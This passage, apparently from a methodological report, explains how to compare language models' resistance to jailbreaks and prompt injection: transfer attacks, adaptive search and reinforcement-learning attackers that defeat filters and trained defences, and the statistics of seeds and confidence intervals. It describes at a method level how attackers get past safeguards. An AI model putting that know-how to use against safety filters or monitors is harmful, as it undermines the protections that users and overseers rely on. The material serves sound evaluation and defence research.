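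To measure similarity, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal representation of every prompt. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the most similar representations in that model. Two models count as similar if their lists overlap a lot. A prompt's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other when the two models were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

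That is only a correlation, so Angell and colleagues also made source models more similar to their targets by training each one to imitate its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with refusals the source model had written. In one of three pairs, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the source became more likely to work on the target, so the target looked less safe even though it had not changed.

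Resemblance probably explains much of this increase, but the extra training on refusals may explain some of it. If that training made the source model harder to jailbreak, the prompts that still worked on it may have been more effective against any model.

Attacks can also transfer between very different models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a prompt developed on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that also worked on OPT-125m, which is less than a five-hundredth of its size. Transfer can work better in one direction than the other. When *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed attacks between open-weight models, the largest model was much less vulnerable to attacks developed on the others.

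*JailBound* (2026) is a typical transfer test. Its attacks come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and it marks the targets in the Qwen family so that readers can allow for the resemblance. The attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and considerably more often on several open-weight models from other families. The paper suggests that filters around the hosted model, its size or its safety training could explain the difference. Another explanation may be that Claude is less similar to Qwen than those open-weight models are.

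### How the source model can decide the ranking

Suppose that a tester who fits messages to each model can get 40 of the 100 recipes out of model A and 60 out of model B, so A really is harder to break. The tester doesn't do this, however, and develops one message per recipe on a source model *S* instead. The success rate on a target model *M* is then

*T*(*S*, *M*) = *E*(*M*) × *c*(*S*, *M*),

where *E*(*M*) is the share of recipes that fitted messages can get out of *M*, and *c*(*S*, *M*) is the share of those recipes that the messages from *S* also get.

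Suppose model C resembles A, so messages developed on C get 75% of the obtainable recipes from A but 25% of those from B. Model D resembles B, so these percentages are reversed for messages developed on D.

| Where the tester developed the messages | Recipes from A | Recipes from B |
|---|---|---|
| On model C | 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% | 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% |
| On model D | 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% | 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% |
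| On A and B separately | 40% | 60% |

A tester who practised on C would report that A leaks twice as much as B. One who practised on D would rank the models correctly but greatly exaggerate the difference. In general, the transfer test wrongly makes A look less safe whenever

*c*(*S*, A) / *c*(*S*, B) > *E*(B) / *E*(A).

Here the right-hand side is 1.5, so the ranking reverses if messages transfer to A more than 1.5 times as well as to B.

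Averaging over source models helps only if the group is balanced. The average over C and D is 20% for A and 30% for B, which ranks them correctly. With three source models like C for every one like D, the averages are 25% for A and 22.5% for B, and the ranking is wrong again. The tester usually knows neither *E* nor *c*, and can't tell from the transfer rate alone whether a model is robust or just unlike the source.

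*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports something similar with real models. In its benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, one language model attacks another in 21 workplace scenarios, for example by trying to get a coding assistant to reveal a previous user's password. The researchers saved 62 successful attacks and replayed each one three times against each of three models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

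| Model the attacks originally beat | Success on Opus 4.6 | Success on GPT-5.4 | Success on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Opus looks like the least safe of the three models against attacks that had beaten Opus, and the safest against the other attacks. Overall, replayed attacks succeeded in 67% of trials on the model they had beaten and in 12% of trials on the other two.

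The scenarios explain part of the pattern. Opus was unusually bad at keeping the previous user's password secret, so attacks that beat Opus often came from that scenario, in which the other models did well. A set of saved attacks therefore reflects the source model's particular weaknesses as well as the wording that works against it.

In a comparison of GPT-5.4 and Gemini, only the attacks developed against Opus come from a third model. They succeeded in five of 36 trials on GPT-5.4 and three of 36 on Gemini, which makes Gemini look slightly safer. But when attackers could adapt to each model, Gemini was clearly easier to break. Eight successes are far too few to establish that the ranking reversed, and a transfer test this small is weak evidence of which model is safer.

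A benchmark built from attacks that have already worked can exaggerate the weakness of the models that were easiest to attack, even if the attacks were collected from several models. Of the 62 saved attacks, 38 had succeeded against Gemini and 12 against each of the other two models. When all 62 are used as a single test set, the attack success rate against Gemini is 5.6 times the rate against Opus. Weighting the three groups equally lowers the ratio to 3.1, which is still higher than the 2.1 measured with live attackers.

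### Training on published attacks

As the first section noted, a model can also score better on a test because its developer trained it on the test's inputs.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this problem in ten guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach a chat model. The guardrail with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from published collections but only 33.8% of new prompts that Young wrote. The accuracy of one of IBM's guardrails fell by only 6.5 percentage points between the two sets.

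Young suspects that some developers had trained on the published prompts. The new prompts could also be harder, since many present a harmful request as business or research. Greater difficulty alone would not explain why one guardrail lost nearly nine times as many points as another, but guardrails could differ in how well they handle such disguises even if none had seen the published prompts. Testing them on new prompts written in the same style as the published ones would help separate the two explanations.

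A comparison by Nasr and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of training. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. A fixed attack succeeded in 35% of scenarios on the original model and 5% on MetaSecAlign. When a search program adapted its attacks to each model, it succeeded in 100% of scenarios on the original and 96% on MetaSecAlign.

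In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the training did raise the median number of queries needed from 14 to 37. That would help against an attacker who can make only 20 queries, but it is much less protection than the fall from 35% to 5% suggests.

### The critique of static tests

Researchers had this argument earlier about image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many attacks find these changes by following the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output changes with each part of the input. A defence can stop these attacks by scrambling the gradient, but the classifier still makes the same mistakes. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this a false sense of security, because an attacker who knows about the defence can design an attack that gets around it.

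Many researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not very well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences whose developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning to each defence. This makes models difficult to compare, because it is hard to tune attacks equally well for each one.

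### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security 2026 conference, brought this critique to language models. The 12 defences that they attacked work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add to or rearrange the model's instructions.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
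- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. A gradient-based attacker targeted only RPO. A language model trained by reinforcement learning attacked RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. It made five attempts per session and received the reply and a score after each, and training updated its weights across sessions. A search program attacked the other eight defences with up to 800 queries per scenario, using a language model to rewrite its most promising earlier attempts. More than 500 people attacked defences from the same eight in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

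The search program's tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email to carry out a task while reading text that contains planted instructions. The fixed attack in the table is a template that comes with the benchmark. In these tests, every defence except MetaSecAlign was applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
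| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |

Most of the original papers reported near-zero attack success rates, including 2% for MetaSecAlign. Against the other four defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time on RPO and 100% of the time on Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. The gradient-based attacker succeeded 96% of the time on RPO.

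The result also depended on what the attacker knew about the defence. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the search got past MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with a full description of it.

The human attackers succeeded in scenarios where even the search program failed. In each of the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The program therefore fell at least 31 points short of the best possible attacker on those scenarios. The humans' rate combines the efforts of many people, while the program had only one run per scenario, so the gap doesn't show that a person is a better attacker than the program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

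As the first section explained, Nasr and colleagues don't offer their results as a ranking of the 12 defences. Their AgentDojo results are more useful for comparing models, because the search used the same scenarios and the same limit of 800 queries for each. Without any defence, the results for four models were:

| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
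| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |

The fixed attack ranked the models in the same order as the adaptive search, except that the search could not separate the last two. Static tests can therefore rank models correctly even when they badly underestimate how vulnerable the models are. But when PIGuard protected the same four models, the fixed attack could not usefully rank them because it succeeded 0% or 1% of the time on each, while the search's success rates ranged from 49% to 71%.

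### Adaptive attacks on agents

Adaptation can also remove most of the difference between two models. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on two agents (models that can use tools), one running on the older Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama 3 8B. In 100 test cases without any defence, ordinary planted instructions succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent.

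Zhan and colleagues then used full access to the models and defences to fit an extra string of text to each combination of model and defence. With these strings, the attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every combination. Averaged over the defences, the success rates were about 79% for Vicuna and 72% for Llama, so the gap shrank from 47 points to about seven. The seven-point gap is a rough figure because the averages cover eight defences for Vicuna and six for Llama.

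An adaptive attack, which is designed to get past a particular defence, can succeed far more often than a strong attack that ignores the defence. One of the eight defences Zhan and colleagues tested is a filter that blocks text that looks like gibberish. On the Vicuna agent, strings optimised without regard to the filter succeeded 24% of the time, while strings designed to get past it succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers tried each set of strings against every defence, the strings usually worked best against the defence they had been designed for. Ranking all eight defences with strings designed for one of them would therefore tend to put that defence last.

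The benchmark by Jain and colleagues measures how much an attacker gains by learning from the target's replies. Each of three models attacked all three, including itself, five times in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and their results, while the target started afresh each time.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
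|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. A one-round test would have shown the three models to be practically equal. After 15 rounds, Gemini looks less safe than the other two, while the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

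More rounds also mean more attempts, so repetition alone could have caused the increase. To check this, Jain and colleagues ran a separate experiment on three scenarios in which some attackers could not see their earlier attempts or the replies. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers who could see this history won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none. In these scenarios, the attackers succeeded because they learned from the replies.

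### Identical or tailored attacks

The bakery's owner could compare the models using identical or tailored attack messages, but either can make the comparison unfair. Identical messages may work better against one model than the other, while the success rate of tailored messages depends on how much skill and effort the tester puts into attacking each model.

The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows that unequal effort can make attack success rates misleading. Participants attacked models with and without the PromptGuard filter. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with the filter and 9.3% without.

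A filter that only blocks suspicious text should not make a model easier to attack. The people who attacked the protected version may have been more skilled or had more practice. The prizes also rewarded short successful prompts, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to submit more versions.

Tailoring an attack doesn't always make it stronger either. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues let the target remember earlier rounds of the conversation. The attacker won 17 of 54 contests with instructions written for a target that forgets, but only eight with instructions written for one that remembers. The difference may be partly chance, but a tester who assumed the tailored instructions were stronger would have underestimated how vulnerable these targets were.

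One remedy is to use the same method of adaptation on both models instead of the same messages. The tester keeps the attacker, feedback and budget the same, and the messages differ because the models reply differently. The AgentDojo search and the benchmark by Jain and colleagues both work this way. The comparison shows which model better resists this method at this budget. As earlier sections showed, another method may rank the models differently, and an attacker can reach full strength against one model but not the other.

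The measured gap between two targets can also depend on the attacker. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, Gemini as the attacker succeeded in 22.9% of contests against another copy of Gemini and 6.7% against GPT-5.4. The rates were 21.0% and 15.2% when Opus attacked, and 6.7% against both targets when GPT-5.4 attacked. The gap was therefore about 16 percentage points with Gemini as the attacker, 6 with Opus and 0 with GPT-5.4.

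An evaluation can use a broad set of attackers and count a goal as achieved if any of them succeeds. The result then depends less on any one attacker, and the evaluation finds more weaknesses. Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, although they also used three times the budget.

As with trained attackers, every attack developed for one model should also be run against the other. Otherwise, a model with ten specialised attacks developed for it will look worse than a model with two. Even when both models face the same attacks, their highest success rates can be too close to 100% to separate them. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100% success rate against models ranging from Phi-3 Mini to GPT-4o. Such models would have to be ranked by the effort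 needed to break each one.

Independent teams help with a different problem, which is that a developer comparing its own model with a competitor's has a reason to attack the competitor's harder. Even developers who sincerely try to break their own defences often fail, as Tramer and colleagues found. But giving each model to a different team would be worse than using one team for both, because differences between the teams could create a large gap in success rates between identical models. Jain and colleagues also held a competition in which 21 teams submitted attackers to run against defences built on the same underlying model, and the attackers' overall success rates differed by up to 23 percentage points.

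Each team should therefore attack both models for the same amount of time, so that the tester can compare the models within each team. Half of the teams should start with A and half with B. Hiding the models' names, as Nasr and colleagues did in their competition, keeps participants from trying harder against a famous model. If most teams find A harder to break, the owner has much better evidence than a single team could provide. If the teams disagree, the ranking probably depends on the method of attack.

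### When a static test is enough

Adaptive tests take a lot of work and aren't always necessary. Suppose the owner changes the bakery model's instructions and wants to know whether the change has broken anything. Sending the same 100 messages before and after the change is a sensible regression check. The two versions are nearly the same model, so resemblance to a source model affects both about equally. If the number of leaked recipes rises from 5 to 20, the change has probably broken something.

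A fall from 20 to five is weaker evidence of an improvement, especially if the developer made the change in response to those messages. MetaSecAlign's results show that the fall can be large even when an adaptive attacker still succeeds almost every time. Keeping some messages secret from the developer helps to show whether the improvement extends to messages the developer hasn't seen, but not whether it would stop an attacker who adapts.

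A static test also suits a threat model in which attackers copy messages from the internet and give up if they fail. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. If most of the bakery's attackers are bored customers pasting in a message they found online, the owner should test both models with the messages now in circulation, weighted by how often people use them. The owner should also update the set regularly, because customers will move on to newer messages.

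A static test can be enough to reject a model. If the owner can accept at most ten leaked recipes and copied messages extract 30 from model B, the owner can reject B without running an adaptive attack. If the same messages extract none from model A, the owner still has to find out how many recipes a determined rival could extract.

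## Variation between seeds, requests and training runs

Even if the bakery's tester treats both models alike in every way covered so far, repeating the whole test will probably give scores other than 40 and 65. The tester may list other recipes, the models may word their replies differently, and a trained attacker may learn another strategy. Two equally safe models would get different scores for the same reasons, so the owner needs to know how big a gap chance alone tends to produce.

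### Where the variation comes from

Chance enters an attack test in four main places:

- The requests are a sample of what people might ask for, and another sample might be easier or harder.
- The target model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can get a refusal one day and a recipe the next.
- Two attackers trained with the same settings but different seeds can learn different strategies.
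- If the developer trained model A again with a new seed, the result would be a slightly different model, which might be easier or harder to break.

The judge can add a fifth source of variation. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives an example with ten replies, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. If the judge is a language model that labels each borderline reply at random, the success rate can range from 70% to 100% for the same replies. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes nearly all of this randomness, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

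The variation between requests and the variation between replies add up in a simple way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that one attempt at request *i* succeeds, and *p̄* is the average over all requests, then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = variance of *p*ᵢ between requests + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The left-hand side is the total variance of a single result, the first term on the right is the data noise, and the second is the prediction noise. Suppose each of the bakery's recipes leaks half the time, so every *p*ᵢ is 0.5. All the variance then comes from the replies. If half the recipes always leak and the other half never do, the average is still 0.5, but all the variance comes from which recipes are on the list. Sending every message 50 times would make the score much steadier in the first case but would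 not affect it in the second.

Repeated runs on the same requests don't show how much the results depend on the choice of requests. In an example from Wang, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and both give the same answers every time. Rerunning the test would show no variation, but A could easily score higher than B on another 100 questions.

### What to repeat for which claim

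The tester has to repeat whatever the claim generalises over.

| Claim | What the tester has to vary | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This attacker gets more of these 100 recipes from B than from A | Replies | Requests, attacker, both models |
| Model B is easier than model A to break with attackers trained this way | Replies, requests and attackers | Both models |
| Training method B produces models that are easier to break than method A does | Replies, requests, attackers and trained models | Both training methods |

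The bakery's owner will use one released model whose weights don't change, so the second claim is the relevant one, and variation between the developer's training runs doesn't matter. But future attackers will differ from the one in the test, so the tester should train several attackers against each model.

Researchers who propose a new safety training method usually want to make the third claim. To support it, they need several models trained with each method and separate attackers for each model. The earlier comparison between Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version involved only one model of each kind, so it is good evidence about those two models but much weaker evidence about safety training by reinforcement learning in general.

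### An interval for the difference

Suppose that a tester tries 200 requests on each of two models, and that the attack succeeds on 30% of them against model A and 38% against model B. The *standard error* of the difference measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of requests to another. If the two sets of results are independent, it is

√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.38 × 0.62/200) = 0.047,

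or 4.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −1 to 17 points. The data are compatible with two equally safe models, and also with a gap twice as large as the measured one.

This calculation treats the attacker as fixed. Suppose that attackers trained with different seeds have true success rates that vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the tester trains *m* of them separately against each model. The standard error of the difference becomes

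√(0.047² + 2 × 0.05²/*m*).

With one attacker per model, the interval runs from about −9 to 25 points. With five it narrows to between −3 and 19, which is still wider than the interval that ignored the seeds. More seeds reduce only the second term, because all the attackers face the same 200 requests. (They also average out some of the randomness in the replies, so the interval for five is slightly too wide.)

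A tester who has trained only one attacker per model can't estimate the 5 points from those runs and has to borrow a figure from elsewhere or leave out the variation between seeds. Five attackers per model give only a rough estimate, so the multiplier on the part of the error that comes from seeds rises from 1.96 to about 2.3.

### Pairing the results by request

The tester can often narrow the interval without collecting more data by comparing the models request by request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever two models answer the same questions. Some requests are easy or hard for an attacker on both models. That shared difficulty affects the two scores equally, so it should not add uncertainty to the difference between them.

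Suppose the 200 requests turn out as follows:

| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on A | 50 | 10 |
| Fails on A | 26 | 114 |

The totals are still 60 successes on A and 76 on B, or 30% and 38%. Only the 36 requests on which the models differ say anything about which is safer. If *b* is the share of requests that succeed only on B, and *a* the share that succeed only on A, the paired standard error is

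√((*a* + *b* − (*b* − *a*)²)/*n*) = √((0.05 + 0.13 − 0.08²)/200) = 0.029.

The interval now runs from about 2 to 14 points and excludes zero, although the scores have not changed. Pairing narrows the interval because the results on the two models have a correlation of about 0.6. If the results were uncorrelated, the paired and unpaired intervals would be the same.

| Attackers per model | Interval without pairing | Interval with pairing |
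|---|---|---|
| Variation between seeds ignored | −1.3 to 17.3 | 2.2 to 13.8 |
| 1 | −8.7 to 24.7 | −7.0 to 23.0 |
| 5 | −3.1 to 19.1 | −0.5 to 16.5 |
| 10 | −2.2 to 18.2 | 0.8 to 15.2 |

Pairing by request hardly helps when there is only one attacker per model, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the attackers. Giving the attackers the same seed on both models probably doesn't pair them usefully, because their training diverges as soon as the two models reply differently.

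Wang measured how much pairing and repetition help on tests of ability. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models with scores around 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because, in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers typically caused more variation than differences between questions did. Averaging may help less on attack tests if most requests nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

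The first few repeats of each question help most. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier scores. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes the randomness of the answers but triples the variance between questions. Changing the temperature also means testing a model that behaves differently from the one customers will use.

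### Counting repeated results once

Five attackers and 200 requests give 1,000 results per model, but these are not 1,000 independent observations, because results that share a request or an attacker are alike. Treating them as independent in the example above would give an unpaired interval of about 4 to 12 points, which would seem to show that the models differ.

Statisticians call such groups *clusters*. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the clusters. Repeated replies to one request also form a cluster. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, handles them by resampling whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40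 to 60% too small. The correct confidence intervals would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Resampling can also account for variation in requests and attackers together. A *bootstrap* imitates rerunning the study by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the results already collected. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) did this 10,000 times, each time resampling both the attack runs, which differed in their seeds, and the 60 test items. It kept the items paired across the conditions it compared. The resulting intervals cover variation across runs and items, but only for the three types of attacker in the study.

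A bootstrap interval can be badly wrong when the score counts a request as achieved if any of many attempts succeeds. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that make many attempts, simulated 100 requests with 100 attempts at each and a 1% chance of success per attempt. The true success rate was 63.4%, but the 95% bootstrap interval contained it in only 4% of simulated tests. Redrawing the attempts can turn a request with one success into a request with none, but never the reverse, so the interval is too low.

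Leaderboards raise another problem because they let readers compare many pairs of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally safe, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The software in *evalci* corrects for every pair, including those the researcher does not report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired analysis to several models, with a test that reduces to Miller's when there are only two.

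### How much the seed matters in jailbreak tests

The example assumed a variation of 5 points. Real attack success rates vary by less than that or by far more, depending on the attack, the target and which part of the test the researchers repeated.

Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attacks on five open-weight models with five seeds each. For most combinations, the success rate varied by at most 20 percentage points between seeds, but for one attack and judge it varied by 50. The test set had only ten prompts, so a single prompt could change the rate by 10 points, and a larger set would presumably have shown less variation. The attacks ranked in the same order with every seed. The researchers conclude that a comparison of how attacks rank doesn't need to report the seed, though they advise averaging over at least three seeds when the rate itself matters. That conclusion is too lenient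 for comparing two models a few points apart, because a single prompt could reverse their order.

The effect of the seed can also differ between targets. *Depth, Not Breadth* repeated one attack on four models with a second seed, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. On three models, the number of requests with at least one success barely changed, from 67 to 69, from 22 to 23, and from 22 to 22. On the fourth, Google's Gemma, it fell from 15 to 8. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded on Gemma, so many of its successes probably depended on one or two lucky replies. Changing the seed alone doubled the gap between Gemma and the model that stayed at 22, from 7 points to 14.

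Results may vary little between runs only because the researchers repeated the steadiest part of the test. *SALSA* (2026) describes an attack in which a trained generator writes strings of text to add to a request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, with 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on 98.6% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five seeds. All five runs used the same generator and changed only the strings drawn from it, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the success rate would change with a newly trained generator. A success rate so close to 100% also left little room for variation. On two other models the rate was 100%, which would have hidden any effect of the seed.

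Results can vary much more between seeds when the attacker explores. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a program that searched for prompt injections that worked on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. It ran each version with five seeds and counted the alerts from a security detector. One version averaged 1.8 alerts per run and the other 4.6, but a single run produced 16 of the second version's 23 alerts, and its other four runs averaged 1.75. Most alerts in the study were false alarms, so part of the variation comes from the detector. If the two versions had been two target models, a tester who ran one seed on each could have reported a large difference in safety between two equally safe models.

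Testing one trained attacker many times doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against teams of simulated agents and averaged each result over 1,000 test games. An average over 1,000 games measures a given attacker's win rate to within about 3 percentage points, but it doesn't show how well an attacker trained with a different seed would do.

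### The average attacker and the strongest one

After training five attackers against each model, the tester can report their average success rate, which estimates what a rival baker can expect from training one attacker, or the highest rate, which estimates what the rival can expect from training five and keeping the best. The highest rate is closer to the model's exploitability.

The average doesn't tend to rise or fall as the tester trains more attackers, but the maximum rises, because every new attacker is another chance to beat the record. If the attackers' rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected results are:

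| Attackers trained | Average rate | Rate of the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 34% |
| 5 | 30% | 36% |
| 10 | 30% | 38% |
| 70 | 30% | 42% |

If two models are equally safe, a tester who trains one attacker against model A and ten against model B should expect the highest attack success rates to be 30% and 38%. To compare maximums fairly, the tester has to train the same number of attackers against each model. Testers do this less often than they should, because after a poor result on one model they are tempted to try again on that model only.

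The average and the maximum can rank two models differently even when each model gets the same number of tries, as the earlier example of 100 training settings showed. This can also happen across seeds. If attackers average 30% on A with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 36% on B with a standard deviation of 2 points, the strongest of five can be expected to reach about 42% on A and 38% on B.

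The maximum is also less stable than the average. If the standard deviation between attackers is 5 points, the average of five attackers has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the maximum has a standard error of about 3.3. Part of the strongest attacker's lead may be luck, which is another reason to choose that attacker on requests that don't count towards the score.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting how far the best result is from the average. It does this for variants of one attack, but the same measure works for seeds:

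(best rate − average rate) / best rate.

The measure is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one works. The paper also proposes *union coverage*, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded. Five attackers that each get 30 of the bakery's 100 recipes might all get the same 30 or get all 100 between them. The average and the maximum would be 30% in both cases, but a rival who can run all five attackers would get 30 recipes in the first case and 100 in the second.

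### When the target is retrained

Researchers can train the same target several times when they study small robots and simulated agents. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained teams of four agents to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking one another. An attacker slightly distorts what each agent sees. The score is the share of agents that reach their goals, so a higher score means a more robust team. Ahmed tested 21 attack conditions and reported the worst one for each team.

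An ordinary team scored 95.8% without an attack and 2.5% in its worst condition. A first defence raised the worst score to 59.2%. Ahmed then added a second stage of training, ran it with three seeds, and got worst scores of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. These average 77.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points.

All three results beat the first defence, and Ahmed concludes that the improvement does not depend on the seed. The evidence for this is limited because the first defence has only one training run, whose 59.2% could be unlucky. If its results also varied by about 6 points, a 95% interval for the 18-point improvement would run from roughly −12 to 48, because four runs are too few to estimate the variation well. The three runs also started from the same partly trained team, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the whole training started from scratch.

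In one of two further checks, Ahmed repeated one type of attack from five random starting points and kept the lowest score. This lowered the scores by 3 to 8 points but did not change the order of the three teams. At the stronger of two attack settings, the ordinary team scored 42.5%, the first defence 68.3% and the second 75.8%. The check makes it less likely that an unlucky search by the attacker caused the ranking, but Ahmed did not retrain the teams for it.

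The second check was a paired bootstrap over the 21 attack conditions. It put the second defence's advantage in average score at 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.9. That interval reflects only variation between attack conditions, so it can't show whether the advantage would remain after retraining.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, trained simulated robots with eight seeds per method. To save computation, they attacked only the robot with the median performance. When they trained a four-legged robot with one version of their method, three of the eight runs got stuck on poor ways of walking, compared with a typical two of eight. That difference could easily be chance, but either failure rate matters to someone who plans to train only once. The median robot would still be good if three of the eight were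 useless, so its results don't show these failures.

Their attack procedure is a good example of comparing maximums fairly. For one family of attackers, they did about 70 training runs against each robot, with different seeds and settings, and kept the strongest attacker. For another family, they did four. Every method faced the same number of runs from each family, so none looked worse because it had faced more attempts.

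A researcher with a limited budget has to decide between more targets and more attackers. Suppose a method's trained models vary in their true success rates by σ_T, and attackers on any one model vary by σ_A. With *t* models and *m* attackers on each, the variance of the method's average rate, leaving requests and replies aside, is

σ_T²/*t* + σ_A²/(*tm*).

Suppose attack success rates have a standard deviation of 6 points between models trained by the same method (σ_T) and 5 points between attackers trained against the same model (σ_A), and there is enough computation to train ten attackers. The standard error for the method's average success rate is 6.2 points if all ten attackers are trained against one model, but 3.1 points if two are trained against each of five models. Adding more attackers against a single model cannot bring the error below 6 points, because that model may be unusually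 safe or unsafe for its training method.

Nobody trains five copies of the largest language models to measure how much results vary between training runs. Claims that a new training method made a model safer therefore usually rest on comparing one model from before the change with one from after.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Repeating a test narrows the interval around its result but doesn't correct systematic errors in the measurement. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that the automated judges marked 37.9% of harmless responses as violations. At that error rate, a model that never produced a violation would score about 38%. Testing it on ten times as many prompts would narrow the interval around 38%, even though the true rate is zero.

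Nguyen and colleagues point out that making more attempts per request can even increase the error, because each extra reply is another chance for a false alarm.

New seeds can't reveal a weakness that the attacker's training method always misses, and readers could then mistake the close agreement between seeds for evidence that the model is robust. New seeds also don't help if the developer of model A trained it on the test requests.

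If the judge mislabels model B's replies more often than model A's, the resulting gap in measured attack success rates does not shrink with more data. With enough requests and seeds, the confidence interval for the gap will exclude zero even if the models are equally safe.

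## Errors in choosing harmful requests and judging success

Badly chosen requests or an unreliable judge can make the less safe of two models look safer, even if the tester treats them identically.

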